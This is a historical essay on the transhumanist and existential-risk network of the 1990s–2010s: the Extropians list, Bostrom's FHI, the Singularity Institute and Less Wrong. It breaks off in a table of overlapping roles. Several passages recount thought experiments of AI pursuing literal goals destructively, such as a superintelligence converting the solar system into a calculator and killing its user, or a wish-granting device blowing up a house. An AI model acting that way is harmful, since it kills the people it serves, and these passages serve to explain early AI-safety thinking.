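# The transhumanist and existential-risk network of the 2010s: its people, funding and ideas, and its part in early AI safety

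## The groups and ideas the network grew from, 1988–2005

In the late 2000s and the 2010s, a small group of organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future shared staff, donors, authors and readers. They included the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford; the Singularity Institute in California, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013; Less Wrong, a discussion site about reasoning; and Humanity+, a membership association for transhumanists. People in these groups wanted to extend human life, reduce suffering and prevent human extinction, especially extinction caused by artificial intelligence. The network produced some of the first research on making advanced AI safe. Several of its founders got to know one another in the 1990s on a mailing list run by a Californian group of libertarian futurists.

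Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence. In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, wrote that most people who think about the future assume that wealth, tools and culture can change while human nature stays the same, and that transhumanists drop this assumption. They use the word "posthuman" for the beings people might become, with far greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom traced the desire for new capacities back to the beginning of the human species.

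Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Nobody has yet been revived. It appeals to transhumanists because someone who expects medicine to defeat ageing in a century or two, but who will not live that long, has few other options.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The term therefore covers more than extinction. A permanent world dictatorship that stopped all progress would count, even if it killed no one.

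Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, gave the early name "Friendly AI" to a superhuman AI built to have goals that are good for people. The word "friendly" refers to those goals, not to the AI's manner.

Effective altruism is a movement, named in 2011, that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. Its members might compare two charities by how many lives each saves per dollar. The movement came after the groups of the 1990s, but many of its members took up existential risk as a cause, and some funded work on it.

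### The Extropians and their mailing list

Max More, an English philosophy graduate, moved to California in the late 1980s to study for a doctorate. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, he had started the cryonics movement in England. In 1988 he founded a magazine, *Extropy*. His collaborator Tom Bell had coined the title as an opposite to "entropy", and More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity for growth. *Extropy Institute* (More, 1998), an information sheet that More posted to his own mailing list, dates the Extropians list to 1991 and the Extropy Institute, a tax-exempt educational corporation, to 1992.

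Members affirmed six principles: Boundless Improvement, Self-Transformation, Self-Ownership, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Self-ownership is a libertarian idea, and "spontaneous order" is a free-market economist's term for order that arises without a planner. The long sample of the magazine's subjects in More's sheet includes smart drugs, anti-ageing treatments and the reform of political institutions, but not catastrophe.

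The community was small. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists 17 issues between 1988 and 1996, with articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the cryptographer Hal Finney and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, among others. The institute's third conference, in San Jose in August 1997, drew 165 people to hear Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). The mailing list had more participants. The Less Wrong post *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. The public archive includes a racist email from Bostrom, for which he apologised in 2023.

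More, Finney, Robin Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg all took part in the list's discussions in 1998, and all six matter later in the network's history. Hanson was then an economist at Berkeley, and Bostrom was a graduate student at the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky turned nineteen that September. Sandberg was president of the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000 (Dieguez 2021).

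One debate that year, for example, was about the "singularity" predicted by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He expected people to create an intelligence greater than their own, after which progress would be much harder to understand than any before it. Hanson thought that conversations about this wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. As he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, including all six of the writers above, to write comments. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September the debate moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) published a version under the same title in *The Transhumanist Reader*, with Bostrom, Hanson, More and Sandberg among the eight authors.

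On the list Hanson went after a calculation of Yudkowsky's. Human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers as capable as those engineers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and at the end of the fourth year the speed is, on paper, infinite.

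Hanson objected that if more thinking time shortened the doubling time in this way, the effect should already have shown up. Humanity had tripled in size since 1930, and far more people worked on computer hardware than half a century before, yet doubling times had not fallen correspondingly. He also did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time they needed. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback. His real argument depended on machines thinking better rather than faster, and Hanson found too little in that argument to examine.

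Finney disputed the claim that people can know nothing about minds far above their own. He pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing of human life, yet correctly treats a large animal as something to avoid, and that people might predict posthuman behaviour at a similarly crude level. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which machine intelligence passes the human level very quickly, from a "soft" one. He thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that nothing would happen, because programmers would never master the complexity of the software. Another member joked about Bostrom's "singleton thesis", the idea that the world may come to have a single decision-making power at the highest level, so list members already knew of that idea by 1998.

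Some of these ideas came from outside the list. Moravec had written about machine minds in the 1980s, and Vinge had published his main essay in 1993. The list brought a philosopher, an economist and a would-be AI builder into the same argument, years before any of them had an institute or a blog. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still disputing the speed of takeoff ten years later. The posts that Hanson selected from the September debate are almost entirely about speed, and hardly anyone in them asks whether the new machines would be safe.

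### A more academic association

The Extropians' politics put off some people, including David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. After he put a manifesto on the web in 1995, a transhumanist wrote to tell him that his beliefs were called "transhumanism". Pearce was doubtful. In an interview with Maitreya One (2017), *Transhumanism 2017*, he recalled that he had associated the word with "libertarian free-market fundamentalism" and the American West Coast. In 1997 Bostrom emailed him searching questions about the manifesto and persuaded him to accept the term. In Lomeña (2007), *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce*, Bostrom remembered that Pearce had taken him for an eminent professor and was probably disappointed to find a graduate student.

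They founded the World Transhumanist Association together in 1998. Bostrom (1998) announced it to the Extropians list on 2 February, in *Announcement*. Its stated aims were to make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline", with a journal and conferences, and to inform the public about the benefits "but also the risks" of the technologies involved. Membership was free, while the Extropy Institute charged $85 a year.

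Over the next two months Bostrom publicly drafted a common statement of belief. He circulated the 27 March draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), for comment. It opens with the expectation that technology will change humanity radically, then defends people's right to use technology on themselves. The last of its seven points is that most transhumanists believe in individual freedom, but transhumanism itself is "politically neutral". A social democrat or a utilitarian could sign that more easily than a pledge to Spontaneous Order. Max More and Natasha More both commented on the draft, as did Sandberg and Pearce, so the difference did not amount to a schism.

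In the fifth point, Bostrom wrote that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless bans kept the great benefits from arriving, and also if advanced technology wiped out intelligent life in a war or disaster. The sixth calls for forums in which people can debate what to do, and for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. This is thin as policy, but the movement's founding statement now gave extinction equal weight with prohibition as one of two ways to lose the future. On 8 April, Bostrom (1998) announced in *Transhumanist Declaration* that a version under that new name was online and "will have to do for now". The Declaration also includes a commitment, absent from the March draft, to the well-being of all sentience, which was Pearce's chief concern.

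In the same message Bostrom asked for good one-sentence definitions of transhumanism. After reading one by Sandberg, he had just rewritten his own to combine a forecast (technology will transform the human condition) with a judgement (using it to overcome biological limits is good). In October, Hanson (1998) proposed in *Defining Transhumanism* to keep only the forecast. He asked those who wanted to keep the judgement why he could find so few people who believed that enormous change was coming and thought it terrible. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a view of this kind in *Wired*, and Bostrom discussed his own work on the subject with Joy soon afterwards.

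Bostrom (1998), in *WTA Update 2*, counted 275 members in the association on 10 October, up from 120 at the end of May. The update also shows how much the association drew on the old list. Its *Journal of Transhumanism* had just published its second paper, by Hanson, on what explosive economic growth would take, and Finney had joined the editorial board. National groups in Europe organised the conferences. Pearce told Sussan (2025), in *Transhumanism 2025*, that the association was the overarching transhumanist organisation for the first decade of the century. He is not a neutral source, but by then the association did have the broader programme of the two.

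### The Singularity Institute and two forums

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence. During the 1998 debate he told the list that with a Manhattan Project behind him, and computing power equal to a human brain, he could have an AI of superhuman scientific ability running within five years. He wrote that he believed in the singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it," and added that others might be able to as well. He thought of intelligence as the source of every other power. On that view, an early superintelligence was the quickest route to everything else transhumanists hoped for, and each year of delay was a loss.

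Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the founding to July. The institute's first purpose was to bring about superhuman AI sooner. In the network's vocabulary, this was a singularitarian project. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and want to bring that about or make it safe.

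Yudkowsky moved from the first of these aims to the second over the next few years. He had assumed that a mind much wiser than any human one would work out what is right and do it, so the builder only had to make the machine clever enough. He came to think this was a mistake, because a machine acts on whatever goals its design gives it, and more intelligence makes it better at reaching those goals without making the goals any better. If that is correct, building AI faster also carries a risk, because the first superintelligence with badly chosen goals may leave nobody able to correct them. The change was under way by 2001, when he put a long draft on Friendly AI on the institute's website. The institute still meant to build an AI, but it now also had to work out what goals to give it.

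Much of the discussion around this took place on SL4, a mailing list that began on 6 February 2000, some months before the institute was founded. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future people could contemplate without alarm. People on the Extropians list also discussed investing, politics and art, while SL4 was for those who already took superintelligence for granted and wanted to discuss its consequences.

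In 2002 Bruce Klein founded the Immortality Institute, a forum devoted to life extension. Its members discussed ageing research, supplements and cryonics, and their stated aim was to defeat involuntary death. By the early 2000s, people drawn to transhumanist ideas could choose a forum that matched their particular interest.

### From a posthuman future to the prevention of extinction

Bostrom turned the Declaration's clause on extinction into a theory. In April 2001 he gave a talk in Palo Alto at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which studied nanotechnology. In a note for the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered a longer version for comment and wondered if it might become a Foresight white paper. It appeared instead in the transhumanists' own journal, by then called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The Oxford University record for Bostrom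 (2002), *Existential risks*, dates the paper to March 2002, lists it as peer reviewed, and gives his affiliation at the time as Yale. Its acknowledgements include Hanson and Brian Atkins, and it cites Yudkowsky's draft on Friendly AI.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorts risks by scope and intensity. A risk is personal, local or global in scope, depending on whether it affects one person, a local group or all of humanity. It is endurable if the victims can recover and terminal if they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divided them into four kinds, with names that echo T. S. Eliot.

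| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster | Someone releases self-copying nanorobots that destroy the biosphere |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government halts technological progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but only a narrow and poor version of what was possible | A human mind copied into a computer improves itself, takes over and imposes its own wishes |
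| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates every activity that does not pay |

Only the first of these has to involve extinction in the ordinary sense. The other three make sense only to a reader who already holds the transhumanist view that a posthuman future is possible and worth having.

The reasoning starts from the hope that people, or their descendants, could one day live far longer and better lives than anyone does now and spread well beyond the Earth. If so, most of what humanity could achieve still lies ahead, and the worst events are those that permanently close off that future. By this measure the two world wars and the Black Death were, in Bostrom's phrase, "mere ripples", because humanity recovered from them. He did not deny that they were terrible for the people who lived through them.

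Bostrom went through the hazards he could think of and concluded that nearly all the serious ones come from advanced technology. His definition rules out giving such technology up, because a humanity that stopped developing would never become posthuman, and so would have suffered a crunch. On this view, humanity needs the dangerous technologies to become posthuman, and the only course left is to get through their arrival safely.

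Existential disasters are hard to prevent because societies can't learn from them by trial and error. People suffered fires, car accidents and epidemics and then adapted, but no one would be left to adapt after a terminal disaster. Each government also has reason to leave the cost of prevention to others, because safety from extinction benefits every country and all later generations. Bostrom thought it "would be misguided" to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, a figure he reached by judgement rather than calculation. He added that even a chance of about 1% would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake.

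From this, Bostrom drew a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under this rule, someone who wants to help humanity as a whole should put preventing such disasters ahead of almost everything else. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. In a note, he added that a million dollars could make "a vast difference" to the research but would have little effect if spent on world peace, which a philanthropist might read as a reason to fund the research.

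Much of the argument probably doesn't depend on transhumanism. Someone who cares about future generations can accept the case for preventing "bangs", or sudden disasters that cause extinction, without wanting to become posthuman.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk treats a crunch, such as a permanent halt in technology, as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. A reader content with humanity as it is has no reason to agree. The hope for a posthuman future also makes these risks more important, since the better the future could be, the more its loss outweighs any present concern.

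AI was not yet the main concern. In his rough ranking of bangs by probability, Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Later writing on AI safety often used examples of this kind.

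He proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Although he later became known for warning about superintelligence, he put it among the technologies to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also defended a pre-emptive strike, as a last resort, against a country that refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere.

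Pearce's concern with suffering also led him to prioritize human survival. He told Lomeña in 2007 that it was "critical that human beings survive to become post-human", because no other species could ever end the suffering of the rest.

The goal of life extension gave transhumanists a reason to hurry, which conflicted with the care needed to avoid extinction. Many of them wanted to reach the posthuman future themselves. Bostrom recognized that if their survival was part of what made that future desirable, even a safe transition would count as an existential disaster if it took eighty years, because almost everyone alive would die before it was complete unless medicine or cryonics saved them. In a note, he put the current death rate at 150,000 people a day. He called the question behind this conflict "a profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is ultimately valuable, and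 did not try to resolve it.

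## An Oxford institute and two blogs: FHI, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, 2005–2009

Bostrom moved to Oxford in 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy, and by 2005 he had an institute there, FHI. The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had begun writing about the future. Martin gave the university more than £70 million that year, its largest gift up to then. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and took his case to the university's development office. FHI staff later told a story in which Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner. Bostrom can no longer say which dinner it was, and Martin died in 2013.

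A small share of the gift paid for a few people at FHI for three years. FHI was one of several institutes in the new James Martin 21st Century School. The others worked on specific problems, while FHI's job was to look out for long-term ones. The school continued to fund it directly until 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians list, joined FHI in January 2006. Both men lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher. The institute remained small and short of money, with three paid researchers besides the director.

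### Enhancement and emulation

FHI began with the old transhumanist subject of improving people. Its first large project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford team, which FHI shared with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, studied cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other techniques that might improve memory, attention or reasoning. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute, Sandberg (2024) recalled that the staff produced the reports they owed and used the rest of their time for the questions that really interested them.

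The best-known argument from this work is the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2006. Suppose someone objects to a treatment that would make everybody slightly more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be better to make everybody slightly less intelligent. Most people say no to that too, which commits them to the view that the present level is about the best possible. That would be a surprising coincidence, so they need to explain it. If they can't, the most likely cause of their objection is status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists.

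An opponent can still answer the test by arguing, for example, that the change itself might be costly or risky, or that there might be a good evolutionary reason for the present level. The test shifts the burden of proof to the opponent by treating a moral intuition as a possible error of reasoning. The same approach appeared repeatedly on the two blogs.

In May 2007 FHI held a two-day workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Transhumanists saw this as a possible way to survive biological death. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap in 2008. They divided the task into scanning the tissue, translating the images into a model and running the model on a computer, and asked what each step would need. Nobody knew how much detail a faithful copy would require, so their estimates of the computing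 power needed varied enormously. A model of the brain as a network of firing neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and one that also tracked the chemistry inside the cells would take about 10²⁵, ten million times as many.

Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 5 books, by Sandberg's count. He admitted that some of this work was done to satisfy grants. By then the staff had settled on three interests: technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophes that could end humanity, and how to think well about such uncertain matters.

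### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

FHI held its first large conference on catastrophes in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008, followed the next day by a workshop for policymakers. AI was one of several topics, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. The organisers also gave attendees an informal questionnaire, whose results are listed among the *Future of Humanity Institute Technical Reports*. The median guess for the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Respondents rated superintelligent AI and weapons built with molecular nanotechnology as the most likely single causes, at 5% each. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so their guesses are poor evidence about the risks themselves. The guesses do suggest that AI had risen in the ranking of risks since 2002, when Bostrom placed it below both nanotechnology and nuclear war.

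The book of the same name came out that year from Oxford University Press. Bostrom edited it with Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astrophysicist and FHI research associate. Most of the authors were established specialists with no tie to transhumanism. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote on accidents with particle accelerators, for example, and the judge Richard Posner on public policy. Beside them were several people from the transhumanist groups:

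- Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, wrote two chapters.
- Robin Hanson, from the Extropians list, wrote on social collapse.
- James Hughes, a sociologist who had run the World Transhumanist Association, wrote on millennial thinking.
- Mike Treder, later managing director of a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded in 2004, wrote on nanotechnology with Chris Phoenix.

For Yudkowsky, who had no degree and had published mainly on the web, a university press was new ground.

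Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases surveys experimental psychology for people who assess disasters. In one study, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to picture one bird covered in oil and base their answer on that image, not on the number of birds. Yudkowsky thought the same thing happens with human deaths, so that the extinction of humanity does not feel a million times worse than a plane crash. He also described how adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable, although it can only make the story less probable. A vivid account of one catastrophe may therefore frighten people more than the larger class of disasters it belongs to.

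The AI chapter opens by warning that people too easily believe they understand the subject. They imagine an AI as a kind of person and so expect it to be grateful or rebellious, but human minds are a tiny sample of the minds that someone could build. A powerful AI could be dangerous without any ill will, like the calculating machine in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of getting this wrong. In a technical failure, the machine does something other than what its builders intended. As an example, he retold a story, probably a legend, about a neural network trained to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead. In a philosophical failure, the machine works as planned but the plan was bad, as when someone who is sure that communism will make everyone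 happy builds an AI to bring communism about.

He also argued that there might be little warning. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each splitting atom set off on average 1.0006 others, and the reaction grew. If the figure had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. An AI that improves its own design might cross a similar threshold, after which each improvement produces more than one further improvement of the same size. The comparison makes a sudden jump conceivable, but it gives no reason to think that AI research has such a threshold. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on this later that year. Yudkowsky also wrote in the chapter that a superintelligence with good goals could deal with most of the other risks in the book.

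Hughes's chapter was almost a reply to his fellow contributor. He described a belief found in many religions, that the present world will soon end and a far better or a terrible one will replace it. He saw the same pattern in secular movements, including his own, and treated the singularity as a modern case. The Singularity Institute was his example of the messianic form, in which a few gifted people will build a benevolent machine that saves everyone else. He warned that people who think this way tend to overrate their own part in history and lose interest in ordinary politics and regulation. Hughes did not call fears of catastrophe baseless, but he wanted people who had them to notice the influence of this old pattern and to put their energy into collective measures.

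Yudkowsky had already cautioned in his chapter on bias that a psychological explanation of why someone believes a thing does not show that the belief is false, and that a critic still has to deal with the facts. That is a fair reply to doubts about whether AI is dangerous, but a weaker one to what troubled Hughes, the idea that a small private institute should try to solve the problem alone.

### Overcoming Bias

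The main public outlet for FHI's interest in how to think well was a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI, started it on 20 November 2006. Its opening statement began, "How can we better believe what is true?" The blog listed FHI as its sponsor. Would-be authors had to send Hanson a link to an essay, and the editors moderated the posts. Anyone could comment on most posts.

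The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* reproduces an early copy of the contributors' list, which has 21 names. It includes Bostrom, Finney, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, five of the six people who had argued on the Extropians list in 1998, but not the sixth, Max More. It also includes academics who had no part in transhumanism, such as the economist Justin Wolfers. A blogger who reported the launch three days later nevertheless titled his post *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006).

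A few people did most of the writing. *Misc Meta*, a note on the running of the blog, lists eight people who had written ten or more posts, with Hanson and Yudkowsky far ahead of the rest. FHI supported the blog but does not seem to have paid its writers. Hanson and his later co-authors stated in Overcoming Bias' *About* that none of the organisations listed as supporters had paid them to blog.

Yudkowsky posted every day from August 2007 until May 2009, because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster. On his own site, he called the experiment "a smashing success" and said the blog got about a quarter of a million page views a month. The essays build on one another, and he grouped them by theme into what readers came to call the Sequences. They cover probability, evolutionary psychology, the misuse of words, quantum physics and ethics, for readers with no special training.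 The essays came out as a book in 2015.

According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky put off his AI research to build a culture that could find and train people to do it. He meant the lessons on reasoning to be useful in themselves and to prepare readers for his views on AI. Three of the essays show how he got from reasoning to AI.

### From lessons on reasoning to AI and death

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about any outcome its owner specifies. The owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning house, and he asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The device meets the request exactly by blowing up the gas main, which throws her body into the street. The owner could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and each further condition would leave something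 else out. People don't notice how much they leave out of a request, because the person they are asking usually cares about the same things. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless the machine that grants it shares all its owner's values.

This is a lesson about the habit of assuming that what is obvious to us is obvious in itself. It is also most of the argument for Friendly AI, and it applies most directly to a machine whose goal someone writes down. A machine that learned what people want from examples would avoid gaps in the wording, but it could still learn the wrong thing, as in the story of the tanks.

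"How to Seem (and Be) Deep" (2007) is about clichés that pass for wisdom, chiefly the saying that death gives meaning to life. Yudkowsky wrote that if people were hit on the head with a baseball bat every week, they would soon find reasons why this was good for them, but someone who had never been hit would not agree to start for the sake of those benefits. He thought an immortal person would refuse death in the same way. Like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, the argument is a way to check whether the reasons for something still persuade when we are not already used to it. It works well against reasons that sound like consolation, but less well against practical worries about a world without death, such as rulers who never leave office, since someone who had never known death might share those worries.

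"Timeless Identity" (2008) came at the end of a long series on quantum physics. Physicists hold that two particles of the same kind have no identity of their own, so exchanging one electron for another leaves the world unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that being the same person tomorrow must therefore depend on the pattern of one's atoms, not on having the same atoms. On this view, if freezing a brain preserves the pattern, a future technology that restores the pattern restores the person. He ended by urging readers to sign up for cryonics. The physics does rule out a theory of identity based on particular atoms, but it does not show that the pattern is enough, which is still a philosophical question. Nobody had settled the empirical question of whether freezing preserves the pattern.

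Shortly afterwards Yudkowsky turned to what a good future would be like. His essay "Free to Optimize" sounds almost like a reply to Hughes. According to *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, he argued that a world with better rules, which people could understand and use to shape their own lives, might be preferable to one with a deity they could pray to.

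In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, despite sharing these lessons, resumed their ten-year-old dispute on the blog over whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson argued from history that farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow far faster, but that the gains had spread widely because inventions leak and people trade. He expected machine intelligence to follow the same pattern, probably by way of brain emulations. Yudkowsky answered that the human brain had stayed the same throughout, so that history was no guide to what would happen once the mind doing the inventing could also be improved. He thought one project might pull ahead of everyone else within weeks or even days. They did not reach agreement, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

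### Less Wrong

By November 2008 Yudkowsky was behind with his other plans and wanted to stop posting daily. In *Whither OB* he told readers that the options included finding more authors, opening the blog to contributions and closing it while it was still good. He favoured keeping it going at a slower pace and starting a separate site where anyone could write. He pointed out that an occasional contributor had written the blog's most popular post, about a professor who put one false statement into every lecture.

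Many readers doubted that it would work. Several pointed to the news site Digg, where popular voting had favoured the lowest common denominator, and others expected users to compete for status or fall into groupthink. Yudkowsky went ahead. According to Timelines Wiki, the domain was registered on 10 December 2008, a trial version went online on 26 February 2009, and posting opened to users on 5 March. Yudkowsky moved his old essays across so the new site would have something to read, and some of its first users came from his SL4 mailing list. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog.

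FHI and the Singularity Institute both supported Less Wrong, in different ways. Yudkowsky (2009) told visitors in *About Less Wrong*, which he later revised, that FHI "brought" them the site but did not necessarily endorse anything on it. FHI seems to have contributed little beyond its name. Trike Apps, a software consultancy in Melbourne, programmed and hosted the site. Editors chose which posts went on the front page, and moderators could delete comments.

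It is harder to establish who paid. In *Whither OB*, Yudkowsky wrote that FHI and the Singularity Institute had both volunteered money for software "if necessary", but this doesn't show that either paid, and the site's code was eventually adapted from Reddit's, which was free. The Singularity Institute employed Yudkowsky, the site's founder, so it supported him while he wrote. Its successor, MIRI, later had a larger part. By about 2017 the LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* page listed it as the site's financial supporter, and LessWrong has since named it as the owner of the domain.

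A points system called karma set the site apart from an ordinary blog. Under the rules in the revised *About Less Wrong*, each vote on a main post changed its author's karma by ten points, and each vote on a comment changed it by one. Users needed 20 points before they could publish a main post, so newcomers had to start with comments or in a less formal discussion area. The site hid comments from most readers once the score fell to minus three. Users could cast downvotes only up to four times their karma, which stopped people from joining merely to vote others down.

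The official advice was to vote for comments that made readers' picture of the world more accurate, whether or not the voter agreed with them. How far people followed that advice is uncertain. The LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ* said that users agreed on so much because better reasoning ought to bring people closer together, but added that the agreement might also be "plain old groupthink". It asked anyone who disagreed with the common view to do "lots of homework" first. It also listed claims that called for particular care, such as having an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. Rules like these spared regular users from repeating the same arguments, but they also meant that critics had to read a great deal of Yudkowsky before getting a hearing.

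People who had read the Sequences could write in shorthand. "Updating" meant changing a belief by the amount that new evidence justifies. "Inferential distance" was the number of steps between what a speaker takes for granted and what the listener already knows. A later essay, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, argued that the site was valuable mainly because people could rely on shared terms and build on arguments that others had already examined. To outsiders, the same terms could sound like the jargon of a sect.

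From the start, Yudkowsky had asked for software to help readers find others living nearby. Local meetup groups formed, where people mostly talked, though some groups also played board games or did reasoning exercises.

Less Wrong readers could quickly become colleagues. In the summer of 2009 fifteen of the site's users lived and worked together in a large house in Santa Clara, California, at the Singularity Institute's invitation. That December Anna Salamon, who worked for the institute, invited more people in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon 2009). The institute would pay for their room, food and, if necessary, flights. She wrote that the experience had made her feel she "was learning to think". Someone also copied the call to SL4, so the older list was still a place to look for recruits.

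A Swedish software developer wrote in the comments that he had given up five weeks of holiday to be there. He had worked on the institute's conference website, on a tool for turning people's guesses about the future into probabilities, and on papers with Carl Shulman, one of the first contributors to Overcoming Bias. An eighteen-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school wrote that he was "slowly waking up" to people treating existential risk as a real problem, and asked what skills he should learn. Another commenter questioned why an institute with such a difficult task was looking for staff among amateurs on a website rather than at Google or Intel.

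The programme also brought in money. Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed members of the institute in February 2011. They said the fellowship programme cost about $15,000 a month and had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". The figure is the institute's own, and they did not explain how much of the money came from the fellows and how much from people the fellows knew. The institute's leadership came to regard Less Wrong as part of its own work. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the executive director listed the site as part of twelve years of "movement-building" that had given the institute a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers.

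## Shared boards, staff, conferences and publications, 2006–2013

Less Wrong brought the Singularity Institute readers and recruits. The institute's formal ties to the other groups came from a few people who held posts at several organizations, and Bostrom held the most. While he directed FHI, he also sat on the board of the World Transhumanist Association. He advised the Singularity Institute too, though the date is less certain. In 2004 he and James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the think tank that Mike Treder later managed.

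The association signed up members and had local chapters, while IEET appointed fellows, who did not have to call themselves transhumanists. Hughes described his politics as "technoprogressive". He thought people should be free to enhance themselves, but he wanted governments to regulate the technologies for safety and wanted health services to offer them to everyone. In 2006 IEET set up programmes on human rights, longer lives and threats to civilisation. That November Hughes resigned as the association's executive director, mainly to give IEET more of his time. According to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), the vice-chair, Giulio Prisco, took over, and Hughes stayed on as secretary of the board.

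### Twelve people and their posts

Some of the people who linked these groups came from outside the old Extropian debates. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, ran a software company called Novamente. Aubrey de Grey, an English researcher on ageing, chaired the Methuselah Foundation, a charity supporting anti-ageing science. Michael Vassar had run strategy at a music-licensing firm before he became president of the Singularity Institute, where Michael Anissimov dealt with the media. Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, directed the Seasteading Institute. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Libertarians Diss Democracy* quotes his call for libertarians to found new city-states on ocean platforms.

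In the table below, 1 marks a documented role as a founder, staff member, board member, adviser or fellow at any time up to 2013. Speaking at a conference, writing for a magazine or standing for election does not count. "Life extension" covers the Immortality Institute and the Methuselah Foundation.

| Person | FHI | Singularity Institute | Humanity+ | IEET | Life extension | Roles and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
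| Nick Bostrom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | FHI director from 2005; Singularity Institute adviser in 2011; Humanity+ co-founder (1998), on its board until January 2010; IEET co-founder (2004) |
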